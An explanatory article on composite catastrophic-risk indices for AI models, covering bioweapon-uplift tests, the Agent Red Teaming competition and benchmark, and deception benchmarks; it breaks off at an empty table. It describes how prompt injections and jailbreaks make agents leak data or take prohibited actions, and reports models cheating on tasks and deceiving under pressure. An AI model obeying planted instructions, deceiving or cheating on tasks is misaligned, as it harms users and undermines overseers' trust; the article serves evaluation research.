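# Catastrophic-risk indices for AI models: how tests of bioweapons help, agent red-teaming and manipulation become one number

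## What these indices are and what they add up

A catastrophic-risk index for AI models is a single number or letter grade published as a measure of how dangerous a model is. Its makers test the model on several quite different things and combine the results, much as a university ranking combines research output, class sizes and reputation surveys. Statisticians call such a number a composite index and each test score in it a component. "Catastrophic" here means harm on the scale of mass casualties or worse, for instance from a biological weapon, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or an AI system that its operators can no longer correct or shut down. The models are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many now also work as agents, carrying out tasks with other software on a user's behalf.

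The plainest example is the Risk Index of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit that works on research and public education about AI risk. It appeared in late 2025 on the organisation's AI Dashboard, a public website with three leaderboards; the other two rank models by what they can do with text and with images. As the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* explained at the launch, CAIS puts the models through the same six tests itself and averages the scores on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower means safer. The six are:

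- Agent Red Teaming, which measures how often attackers get an AI agent to break its rules, either by talking it round (a "jailbreak") or by hiding instructions in material that the agent reads (a "prompt injection").
- The refusal set of the Virology Capabilities Test, which puts expert-level questions that could help someone do harm with viruses, and records whether the model declines.
- Humanity's Last Exam miscalibration, which compares a model's stated confidence with its actual accuracy on 2,500 very hard academic questions.
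- MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure will state something that it does not believe.
- Machiavelli, which measures how much a model deceives while it pursues goals in 30 text-based games.
- TextQuests Harm, which measures how readily a model does wantonly harmful things in text adventure games.

All the tests have the same weight in the formula. Overconfidence on exam questions is therefore weighted the same as willingness to answer hazardous questions about viruses, which is odd for something called a "Risk Index".

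### The scores of May 2026

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly report card on AI companies from the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, reprints the CAIS dashboard's six scores for the leading models of eight developers as of May 15, 2026. Lower scores are safer on all six.

| Model (developer) | Agent Red Teaming | Virology, not refused | Exam miscalibration | MASK | Machiavelli | TextQuests Harm | Average |
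|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 44.5 | 42.3 | 28.1 | 17.1 | 56.0 | 20.8 | 34.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 41.5 | 84.0 | 41.9 | 9.9 | 52.0 | 24.4 | 42.3 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 90.1 | 43.9 | 42.5 | 48.3 | 53.7 | 3.9 | 47.1 |
| GLM 5.1 (Z.ai) | 75.8 | 98.4 | 58.5 | 15.8 | 56.6 | 22.0 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3.6-max-preview (Alibaba) | none | 99.5 | 66.3 | 38.5 | 60.1 | 17.2 | 56.3 |
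| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 68.0 | 99.5 | 50.3 | 53.8 | 55.7 | 18.8 | 57.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | 90.9 | 100.0 | 57.1 | 32.6 | 54.6 | 26.2 | 60.2 |
| Mistral-large-2512 (Mistral) | 90.9 | 100.0 | 80.5 | 58.6 | 66.1 | 19.5 | 69.3 |

The arithmetic for Claude Opus 4.7 runs:

(44.5 + 42.3 + 28.1 + 17.1 + 56.0 + 20.8) / 6 = 208.8 / 6 = 34.8

A six-point change on any one test thus moves the index by one point. Suppose a new Claude model answered every virology question correctly and matched Opus 4.7 on everything else. Its index would rise by (100 − 42.3) / 6, or 9.6 points, to 44.4. It would lose first place to GPT-5.5 but still rank ahead of the other six models.

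The figures in the virology column make sense as the share of hazardous questions that a model did not refuse. The Future of Life Institute describes them as refusal rates but also marks a lower average as better. Both can't be right, because a model that refused everything would then get the worst possible score. If the figures are instead the share not refused, the DeepSeek and Mistral models refused none of the questions, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused 57.7%.

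Meta's Muse Spark has no scores, so it is missing from the table. Qwen has no result for Agent Red Teaming, so its average of 56.3 is the mean of the other five tests. Leaving a test out has the same effect as giving the model its own average as its score on that test, and only Claude and GPT, of the seven models that took Agent Red Teaming, scored better than 56.3. Qwen's six-test average could be anywhere from 46.9 to 63.6 depending on the missing score, which would place it anywhere from third to seventh. If the missing score fell within the range of the other seven models' scores on that test, Qwen would place between fourth and seventh. Its fifth place is therefore less certain than Mistral's last place.

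When the index launched, Claude Opus 4.5 had the best average, 33.6. About half a year later, a newer model in the same line led with 34.8 on the same six tests, which is very slightly worse. A 1.2-point difference in the average could come from a 7.2-point difference on a single test, and the published scores have no margins of error, so the comparison doesn't show whether Claude became safer or less safe. It does rule out a large improvement at the top of the table, at least as these six tests measure it. Google's position also changed little. At the launch, the Center for AI Safety ranked Gemini 3 Pro as the strongest model on nearly all general capability tests and ninth on the Risk Index. Gemini 3.1 Pro came sixth of eight in May.

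The main American developers have since released successors to the models in these results. By December 2026 the current models included Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and Grok 4.7, all of which feature in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. That article covers a different set of tests, from the AI security company Gray Swan, and its results suggest that standings can change quickly. Prompt injection attacks succeeded against two versions of Gemini 4 only 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attempts, the lowest rates of any model. In May, Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 68 on Agent Red Teaming, far behind Claude and GPT. The two tests differ, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but Google's May ranking is probably a poor guide to how vulnerable its December models are to prompt injection.

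### Capability, propensity, safeguard and risk

People often use "dangerous" to mean several things, and an index can mix them without anyone noticing. A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could contribute to mass harm, whether or not it would do it. Propensity is how readily a model does a harmful thing in a given situation, such as lying to a customer to close a sale. A safeguard is anything that stops a capable model from giving harmful help, such as training that makes the model refuse or a separate filter that blocks the answer. Safeguards and propensity overlap, since a trained refusal is itself a propensity to decline. Risk is how likely some harm is in the world outside the model and how bad it would be.

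A made-up example shows why the difference matters. Suppose testers send the same 100 hazardous biology requests to two models. Model A could give useful help with 60 of them, but it refuses nine in ten, whether or not it could help, so it gives about 6 useful answers. Model B knows little biology and could help with only 5, but it refuses nothing, so it gives 5. A test that counts unrefused requests scores A at 10 and B at 100, where lower is safer, even though they gave nearly the same amount of useful help. If someone then finds a way around the refusals, the model that scored as safer gives far more useful help, because A's useful answers rise to 60 while B's stay at 5.

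Even those counts don't measure risk, which depends on how many people want to do such a thing, whether they have the materials and laboratory skill, and how much better they would do with the model than without it. Researchers call this last difference uplift.

Sorted this way, the six CAIS components cover less ground than the index's name suggests. Agent Red Teaming and the virology questions mostly test safeguards. MASK, Machiavelli and TextQuests test propensities. Miscalibration, which concerns whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, fits neither heading well. No component measures a dangerous capability, though the launch newsletter twice calls the ranking a "risk capabilities index".

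The Future of Life Institute values these tests because their results correlate only weakly with general capability. If more capable models scored higher on safety tests, each new model would look safer simply because it was more capable, and a company could present ordinary progress as progress on safety, a practice known as "safetywashing". That is a good reason to leave capability out of a measure of *safety*, but a weaker reason to leave it out of a Risk Index. An incompetent model and a brilliant one can get the same score if neither has safeguards, even though only the brilliant one could do much to help cause a catastrophe.

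The problem extends beyond CAIS. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring them) and found that 79% reduce safety to pass or fail, which leaves out how severe a failure would be. The paper also criticizes treating refusal rates as measures of real-world outcomes, because halving a model's score for toxic language may not halve the harm that language does. It found that 81% of the benchmarks covered only risks their designers had defined in advance, so a low score can mean that a model is safe or that it fails in ways nobody thought to test.

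Refusal is also a flawed measure because a model can score perfectly by refusing everything. To guard against this, the FORTRESS test from Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI, pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on a similar topic, such as a plan to repeat a crime with a history of that crime. A model that refuses both shows up as over-cautious. The CAIS virology component has no paired harmless requests, so a model that declined every question would get a perfect 0, and the index would not reflect the help that legitimate virologists lost.

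### Two other indices

Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform with a first report on the third quarter of 2025. The platform tracks models from 15 developers worldwide in four domains: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. In each domain, the platform gives each model a capability score, a safety score and a Risk Index based on both. A higher Risk Index means more danger.

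The newest of the three indices comes from EuroSafeAI, a group of academic researchers. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, present its Systemic Risk Index, which appeared in September 2026 and draws on 1,188 test items from 19 public benchmarks to rate 18 models. It covers the four risks that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI singles out: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The output is a score from 0 to 100 with a grade from F- to A+, and higher is safer, the reverse of the CAIS scale. (EuroSafeAI also publishes an Alignment Index, which rates models on four dimensions derived from EU requirements and is a separate product.)

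The CAIS and EuroSafeAI rankings are surprisingly similar. Eight developers have results in both, and their order is the same except that Google and Alibaba swap places. The match is more striking because EuroSafeAI pools several models per developer, while the CAIS table has one. This is some evidence that neither ranking is an accident of its particular tests. It is much weaker evidence about catastrophic risk, because both indices rely on how models respond to test prompts, and a tendency to refuse cautiously would improve a developer's position in both.

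The Future of Life Institute's index has a similar name, but it grades companies rather than models. Seven experts review 37 indicators, from whistleblower policy to military contracts, and the CAIS scores are one of those indicators. The two indices can differ widely. xAI's Grok 4.3 came third of eight on the CAIS Risk Index in May, and xAI itself received an F in the same report.

### From test results to a published number

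Anyone building an index has to choose tests, put the results on one scale, weight and combine them, and explain what the final number means.

The choice of tests can change which model ranks first. The Future of Life Institute lists three other composite safety scores beside the CAIS index, for the same eight developers and nearly identical model versions. On Stanford's HELM Safety, which combines five tests of jailbreak resistance, social bias and the like, Alibaba's Qwen comes first with 0.98 out of 1. On AIR-Bench, which checks whether models refuse requests in 314 categories taken from regulations and company policies, Z.ai's GLM 5.1 leads with 0.94. Claude Opus 4.7 leads on the CAIS index and on TrustLLM, a broad test of trustworthiness, where it scores 0.62. Mistral's model ranks last on all four.

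Tests also go out of date. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #82*, from September 2026, discusses a new benchmark of how often AI models cheat on tasks. None of the six components in the May table measures this directly. iAfrica reported that rates on Gray Swan's test of the same behavior ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Grok 4.7 at 50.9%. These differences would matter in any average that included them.

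All six CAIS results already lie between 0 and 100, but their points measure different things. A 50 in the virology column means that a model let through half the hazardous questions, while a 50 for miscalibration describes a gap between confidence and accuracy. Adding them treats a point on one as worth a point on the other. Equal weights are also a choice. Weighting each result at one sixth reflects a view about what matters, and someone who worried mainly about pandemics would be unlikely to choose it.

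The CAIS index takes the plain average of its test results, so a good result on one test can make up for a bad one on another. Grok 4.3, for example, finished third because it caused very little harm in the text adventures, even though attackers succeeded against it about nine times in ten on Agent Red Teaming. EuroSafeAI lets readers switch from the average to a worst-case score and decide how strongly a model's general capability should count against it. Concordia AI does not combine its four domains into one score. Gray Swan (2026) leaves most of the combining to the reader. When it launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker of 17 benchmarks, it named misuse of capabilities, the strength of safeguards and the behaviour of agents as separate things to evaluate, and reported results for individual tests.

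The makers of an index have little control over how people interpret it. Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore the EuroSafeAI dashboard freely and then fill in a questionnaire. Twenty reported that they understood whether a higher or lower score was better, but only ten reported that they understood what the score does not represent. The sample was small, the researchers recruited whoever was convenient, and people tend to overstate their own understanding, so the true figure for the last question may well be lower.

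## Measuring help with biological weapons

The virology column in the May 2026 table records whether a model answers hazardous questions or declines them. That is only one meaning of "helps with bioweapons". Other tests check whether the model knows the relevant facts or can work out why an experiment failed. In the most expensive tests, researchers give people a task, let some of them use the model, and compare how well the two groups do.

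Only trials with people measure uplift directly. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026; CBRN means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) defines material uplift as the capability a model gives an adversary beyond what other public sources already allow, so a model that recites a textbook gives no uplift to someone who could easily have found the textbook. The other tests are cheaper substitutes for these trials, and how well they work as substitutes is an empirical question.

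### Testing what a model knows

The standard test of hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced it as a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, which experts wrote at a cost of more than $200,000. It is a "proxy" because publishing questions about building weapons would itself be dangerous. The experts instead asked about facts that are closely related to the dangerous ones or lead up to them, and they removed anything sensitive or export-controlled. Some later work uses fewer questions. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), a paper on making models forget things, lists about 3,670, of which roughly 1,270 are on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

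WMDP's designers wanted to check whether researchers had removed hazardous knowledge from a model, and accuracy works well for that. Accuracy is a weaker measure of how much a model could help someone make a weapon. Epoch AI, a research institute, describes the questions as textbook-like. They are also harmless in themselves, so a well-behaved model has no reason to refuse them. *SoSBench* (2025) points out that the results therefore can't directly show how well a model's safety training works.

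Most current models can answer the questions anyway. EuroSafeAI scores WMDP in reverse, so that a correct answer counts against the model, and no developer scores above 9.9 out of 100. These scores use the dashboard's worst-case setting, which keeps the worst result from several rewritten versions of each question and so exaggerates the models' knowledge. A program that guessed at random among four options on each of five versions of a question would be right at least once 76% of the time, and would score only 24. Emmerson and colleagues display the WMDP result but leave it out of the grade, which seems right.

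### Testing whether it can fix an experiment

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures whether a model can help when an experiment goes wrong, which takes more than knowing the facts. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, developed it with the Center for AI Safety, which also produces the Risk Index that includes the VCT. Fifty-seven virologists worked on the 322 questions, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, and experts also reviewed them. The questions cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting, often with an image to interpret. They leave out explicitly hazardous material, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes, but much of what remains is dual-use, because a vaccine researcher and someone trying to make a weapon could need the same answer.

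*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a format in which each question comes with 4 to 10 statements. To get a question right, the test-taker must identify all the correct statements and no others. Someone who tossed a coin for each statement would get a four-statement question right about 6% of the time and a ten-statement question right about 0.1% of the time.

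This helps to explain the low human baseline, which does not measure how much virologists know about their field in general. About three dozen leading experts took portions of the test and averaged 22%, as Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported in May 2026. They worked alone for 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI and colleagues.

Models passed that baseline quickly. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the experts on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic reported that Claude went from below the baseline to comfortably above it within a year. By May 2026, the latest models scored between 55% and 61%, about the same as teams of top virologists.

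Scores labelled "VCT" don't always come from the same set of questions. Beam's developers count 279 questions in the full test rather than 322, and they use only the 107 that don't need an image. Experts scored 21.1% on that subset, so it isn't obviously easier than the full test. With 107 questions, a score of around 60% has a margin of error of about nine points either way, so a gap like the one between 55% and 61% would mean little.

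### From refusals to a risk score

The Risk Index's VCT score is 100 minus the refusal rate on a subset of VCT questions that experts labelled as hazardous. The score doesn't measure accuracy, so a model that answered every question would score 100 even if all its answers were wrong.

The labels matter a lot because the right response to many dual-use questions depends on who is asking. A newer test, described in SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, handles this more carefully. Fifteen specialists with PhD-level expertise wrote its 542 prompts by hand, and each prompt needed consensus approval over three rounds of review. The specialists sorted the prompts into three sets, including one of 249 prompts about the highest-risk information, which models should refuse to give anyone, and one on dual-use biomedical research. Unlike the CAIS component, the test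 measures over-refusal as well as under-refusal.

The CAIS component also no longer separates most of the models. In May 2026, five of the eight, those from Z.ai, Alibaba, Google DeepMind, DeepSeek and Mistral, scored between 98.4 and 100. On a hundred-question test, that spread would be a difference of one or two answers. The only informative differences left are among Claude, Grok and GPT.

### Why refusal tests disagree

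EuroSafeAI bases its grade for this kind of weapon on two other tests, HarmBench and SOSBench. HarmBench contains direct requests for help causing chemical or biological harm, and a model fails if it gives step-by-step instructions. SOSBench covers six scientific domains in more technical language, and a model fails if its answer makes the requester more capable than general knowledge would. The table shows results from both tests alongside the CAIS refusal rates and the reversed WMDP scores. Higher numbers are safer in every column.

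| Developer | Hazardous VCT questions refused (CAIS) | HarmBench | SOSBench | WMDP, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 57.7 | 94.4 | 77.0 | 8.1 |
| OpenAI | 16.0 | 96.2 | 68.6 | 4.9 |
| xAI | 56.1 | 95.5 | 35.4 | 5.9 |
| Z.ai | 1.6 | 95.3 | 30.3 | 3.8 |
| Google | 0.5 | 97.2 | 24.6 | 4.2 |
| Alibaba | 0.5 | 85.7 | 21.4 | 3.6 |
| Meta | none | 59.4 | 15.7 | 9.9 |
| DeepSeek | 0.0 | 50.5 | 8.0 | 1.2 |
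| Mistral | 0.0 | 18.8 | 0.0 | 8.1 |

xAI's models score 95.5 on HarmBench and 35.4 on SOSBench. EuroSafeAI gives the company a B- for this domain, which is simply the average of an A+ and a D+. Someone who had seen only one of the two tests would come away with a very different idea of how xAI's models respond to dangerous requests.

The order of developers also changes. Google comes first on HarmBench and fifth on SOSBench, and the reverse is true of Anthropic. The top five on HarmBench are within three points of each other, but their SOSBench scores span more than 50 points. Scores on SOSBench also differ among the developers that are all near zero refusals on the CAIS component.

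The most likely explanation is the wording. Models can easily recognise a request that openly asks for help with an attack, and developers have had years to train them to refuse it, while the purpose of a technical question is less obvious. HarmBench has also been public since 2024, so models may have seen its requests in training. Emmerson and colleagues therefore leave the original wordings out of their scores, but models may still recognise a paraphrase.

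The comparison calls for caution because the EuroSafeAI columns again show worst-case results and pool several models per developer. A human rater also checked eight chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear prompts that the pipeline had rewritten as realistic scenarios, and found that only five still tested the original harm. These rewriting errors add noise to both tests, but they could hardly produce the 60-point gap between them.

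### Trials with people

None of the tests described so far has a person attempt a task. Early trials that did were mostly too small to support firm conclusions, and Zhang and colleagues note that some had as few as 8 to 10 participants. A comparison of people with and without GPT-4 found no statistically significant effect. Anthropic's trials with Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 found notable uplift in planning how to acquire a bioweapon, which contributed to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4.

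Their own study, from February 2026, was done entirely on computers. Ten people, mostly with arts or social science backgrounds, answered biology questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did longer coding and planning tasks with either AI or only the internet. The longest task allowed up to 13 hours. The AI group could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, after its release, Claude Opus 4.

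AI had a big effect on novices' accuracy, which was about 5% without it and a little over 17% with it, or roughly three and a half times as high. The headline figure of 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio, which makes the effect sound larger than it was. On VCT questions, AI raised the novices' average from 5.1% to 27.7%, above the experts' 22.2%, but the novices had up to an hour and a half for each question, at least three times as long as the experts.

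AI didn't help on one task, a long virology planning exercise. The internet-only group scored slightly higher than the group with AI, 58.2% against 53.4%. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key published paper, and they suspect this removed much of AI's advantage. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions for that task, so the result is weak evidence.

Of the participants with AI, 89.6% showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. Refusal rates measured on single questions may therefore overstate how well safeguards protect against someone who has hours to rephrase a request and several models to try.

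The largest trial in a physical laboratory, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), came out the same month. It recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks represented the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the end product. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials they needed. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off, so refusals should have mattered less than they would for ordinary users. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

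The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI completed them, compared with five without it.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| VCT questions (Zhang and colleagues) | 27.7% | 5.1% |
| Questions on handling human pathogens (Zhang and colleagues) | 41.3% | 10.4% |
| Planning exercise with the key paper supplied (Zhang and colleagues) | 53.4% | 58.2% |
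| Growing cells in the laboratory (Hong and colleagues) | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| All three core laboratory tasks (Hong and colleagues) | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only nine of the 153 people succeeded, which is too few to show that AI made no difference. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI either cutting the chance of success by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few people finishing, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. Before the results were known, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish.

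Other results lean towards a modest benefit. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of 22 intermediate steps and succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The pooled estimate is more informative than the headline comparison, but the researchers chose this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished.

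### From answering questions to succeeding in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for their high scores on VCT. Models of that generation multiplied novices' VCT scores by about 5.4 in one study and their success at laboratory tasks by perhaps 1.4 in the other. The participants and tasks differed, so the ratio between these figures can't be used to convert VCT gains into laboratory gains. Even so, using the VCT figure to predict the laboratory gain would have greatly overestimated it.

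One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people pick up by doing and watching. This fits with two findings. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and people who used AI more heavily did no better at growing cells. But the second finding is weaker evidence than it looks, because people may have used AI more when they were stuck.

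*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by researchers from SecureBio and the RAND Corporation, suggests that bad advice was also a large part of the problem. The researchers went through the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA assembly task, which began with choosing the right pieces from a supplied set. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as getting this right. But many had requested several pieces, including wrong ones, and 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt. Another four chose an unsuitable method. That left 29 people with a workable plan, of whom 12 succeeded.

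The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore as high as 41% (12 of 29), compared with 21% (12 of 56) on the original count. People who planned well may also have been more careful in the hands-on work, so the others might not have reached 41% with the right plan. Still, participants also often failed to choose the right pieces, which can be done at a desk and which a model that beats most virologists on written questions might have been expected to help with.

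Written tests give the model a well-posed question and mark its reply, but a novice has to know what to ask, supply the right context and notice when the answer is wrong. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has studied cold war weapons programmes, told Hindustan Times that people who need a model's help won't know when its advice is bad.

Longer written tests narrow the gap somewhat. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests models on writing complete, workable plans for assembling DNA rather than answering separate questions. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 27.0% of the protocol-development tasks, and 14 of the 50 remained unsolved after ten attempts each. The plans usually failed on checks that an experienced biologist would make routinely, and rarely because of missing knowledge. A test of separate facts would miss these failures.

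Written and simulated tests can also underestimate a model. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a model wrote the control scripts for a laboratory robot, which then assembled DNA in all three attempts. The model did better there than in simulation because the researchers showed it the error messages and it corrected its mistakes. This shows that a robot can supply some of the manual skill novices lack, though three runs of one routine procedure don't prove much about building a weapon.

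Even a perfect measure of uplift would not measure risk. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated a finding of fivefold uplift in a future trial like Hong and colleagues' with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it is another reason not to treat scores on a biology test as proportional to danger. Researchers are still studying how well those scores track laboratory ability. In October 2026, the UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* announced a grant for research on this question.

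### Newer models and more skilled users

One good reason not to take comfort from the laboratory trial is its age. The participants mostly used models from the first half of 2025, and four new frontier models with better biological abilities appeared in the six months it took to publish the results. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back and cope much better with poorly written prompts, so they expect future trials to find more uplift. Hong and colleagues, who ran the trial, warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. They planned to publish a follow-up trial in late 2026, but the models it tests are likely to have successors by then too.

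The second objection is that novices may be the wrong people to test. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that people with university-level training in biology may gain more, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Anthropic's trials with PhD-level experts support part of this. Experts using Claude Opus or Mythos, a more capable model to which Anthropic restricted access, worked much faster and wrote better virology protocols than experts with only the internet. But all the protocols contained errors that would have made them fail in a real experiment.

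*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest path to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience among SecureBio's scientists. The trial offers some support, since more than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard without a mentor. Far fewer completed the later tasks, which suggests that inexperience still offers some protection.

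These objections weaken the case for reassurance, but a VCT score still doesn't measure uplift. To find out whether newer models help more, researchers would need to run the trial again, preferably with biology graduates as well as beginners. Even that would leave some of what matters most untested. Researchers can use harmless stand-ins, but making the components of a real weapon to see whether AI helps would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention.

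## Measuring attacks on AI agents and harmful tasks carried out

In the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, people attack AI agents to find weaknesses in their defences, and a high score means that the agents often broke their rules. Grok 4.3's score of 90.1 in May 2026 is therefore a sign of weak defences. Although the name could suggest otherwise, the benchmark doesn't test how well agents attack other systems, so the score isn't evidence that Grok would be a good hacker.

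ART covers both direct misuse, where the attacker is the person using the agent, and prompt injection, where the user is innocent and a third party has planted the instructions. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses the term "agent hijacking" for prompt injection. Training a model to refuse harmful requests helps against direct misuse but does less against prompt injection, because the planted instruction may look harmless. For example, forwarding a document is ordinary, so the agent has to notice that its user never asked for it.

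### From a competition to a benchmark

ART grew out of a public competition that Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025. The UK AI Security Institute sponsored it along with several developers whose models were among the targets, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models, without knowing which model they faced. They made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded.

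The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with a job for the agent, simulated tools, rules, and a specific violation for attackers to cause. In one, the agent is a medical clerk who must not reveal other patients' records. In another, it sells insulin, for which the legal maximum price is $35 a vial, and attackers try to make it charge $350. The violations fall into four categories: leaking confidential information, adopting goals that conflict with the agent's instructions, producing prohibited content such as scams, and taking prohibited actions. AI judges ruled first, and human experts were available for appeals.

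These would be serious failures for a hospital or a pharmacy, but they are far less severe than mass casualties. ART is only indirectly relevant to catastrophic risk. An agent that breaks its rules in a pharmacy may well break them elsewhere, and the damage then depends on what the agent has access to.

Even within the competition, the attack success rate depends on the denominator. Dividing successes by attempts gives 3.4%. The organisers divided by user sessions instead, which gives an average of 12.7%, presumably higher because a session could contain several attempts. Measured by the share of the 44 violations that attackers produced at least once, the rate is 100% for every model.

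The overall success rate also depends on the mix of attack types. Prompt injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%. For prohibited actions, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. The overall average of 12.7% implies that about a third of the sessions used prompt injections. With an even split, the average would have been 16.4% for the same agents, even though they were no less secure.

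To build the benchmark, the researchers filtered the successful attacks with a stricter AI judge and took up to five good ones for each pairing of a model with a target violation. They collected 4,700 of a possible 4,840 (44 × 22 × 5), so nearly every pairing had a full set. When they ran these attacks on 19 models, a single attack per violation produced between 20% and 60% of the violations, depending on the model. Ten attacks per violation produced nearly all of them on most models, including two that had not been in the competition.

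Every attack in the benchmark had therefore already worked on at least one model. An ART score is closer to a measure of how well a model withstands a selection of the best attacks from spring 2025 than an estimate of how often an average attacker succeeds. CAISI notes that leading models increasingly resist known, fixed attacks, so a good score on an ageing set may partly reflect familiarity with that kind of attack. Gray Swan planned to refresh ART through later competitions for this reason.

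One of those later competitions dealt only with prompt injection, and Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed the results. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 people launched more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models and compromised all of them. Success rates varied sharply between models. Attacks that worked on the more robust models tended to work on the weaker ones, but not the other way round. This is a reason to trust ART's ranking of models more than its scores, since an attack that beats Claude will probably beat most of the models ranked below it.

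Another advantage of the benchmark is that someone outside the companies runs it on every model, whereas developers choose their own tests when they report on prompt injection. VentureBeat found that Anthropic used ART, among other tests, for Claude Opus 4.8, while OpenAI used an internal evaluation for GPT-5.5, so readers can't rank the two models from the companies' reports.

The mixture of attack types causes a different problem for models that anyone can download. The Future of Life Institute records that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral release the full weights of their leading models (the numbers that make up the trained network) with no safeguards against tampering. Someone who wants to misuse such a model can retrain it to stop refusing, so they don't need to persuade it with prompts. But a company that uses the same model to handle its email still needs it to resist prompt injection. Zico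 Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, made a similar point to TechCrunch, as iAfrica reported, saying that businesses hosting an open model themselves want it to behave reasonably by default. DeepSeek's 90.9 on ART is useful to those businesses but much less useful for judging deliberate misuse.

### How many tries the attacker gets

The Future of Life Institute's table of CAIS scores omits the number of attempts allowed for each ART result, which can affect the result more than the choice of model. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 2%, that chance is 2% for one attempt, 18% for ten and 87% for 100. A developer and a critic could therefore report very different success rates for the same model, and both be accurate.

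Independence is a strong assumption, though. If an agent always fails in 2 of 100 scenarios and never fails in the other 98, attackers again succeed 2% of the time on the first try, but repeated attempts don't raise that rate. Real agents fall somewhere between these cases, and an attacker who learns from each failed attempt may do better than the formula predicts.

Gray Swan's results from December 2026 show how much difference this can make. They give the share of cases in which a prompt injection succeeded within 15 attacks. The figure for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro comes from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. The table's other two columns are calculations that assume attempts are independent.

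| Model | Within 15 attempts (reported) | One attempt (calculated) | Within 100 attempts (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
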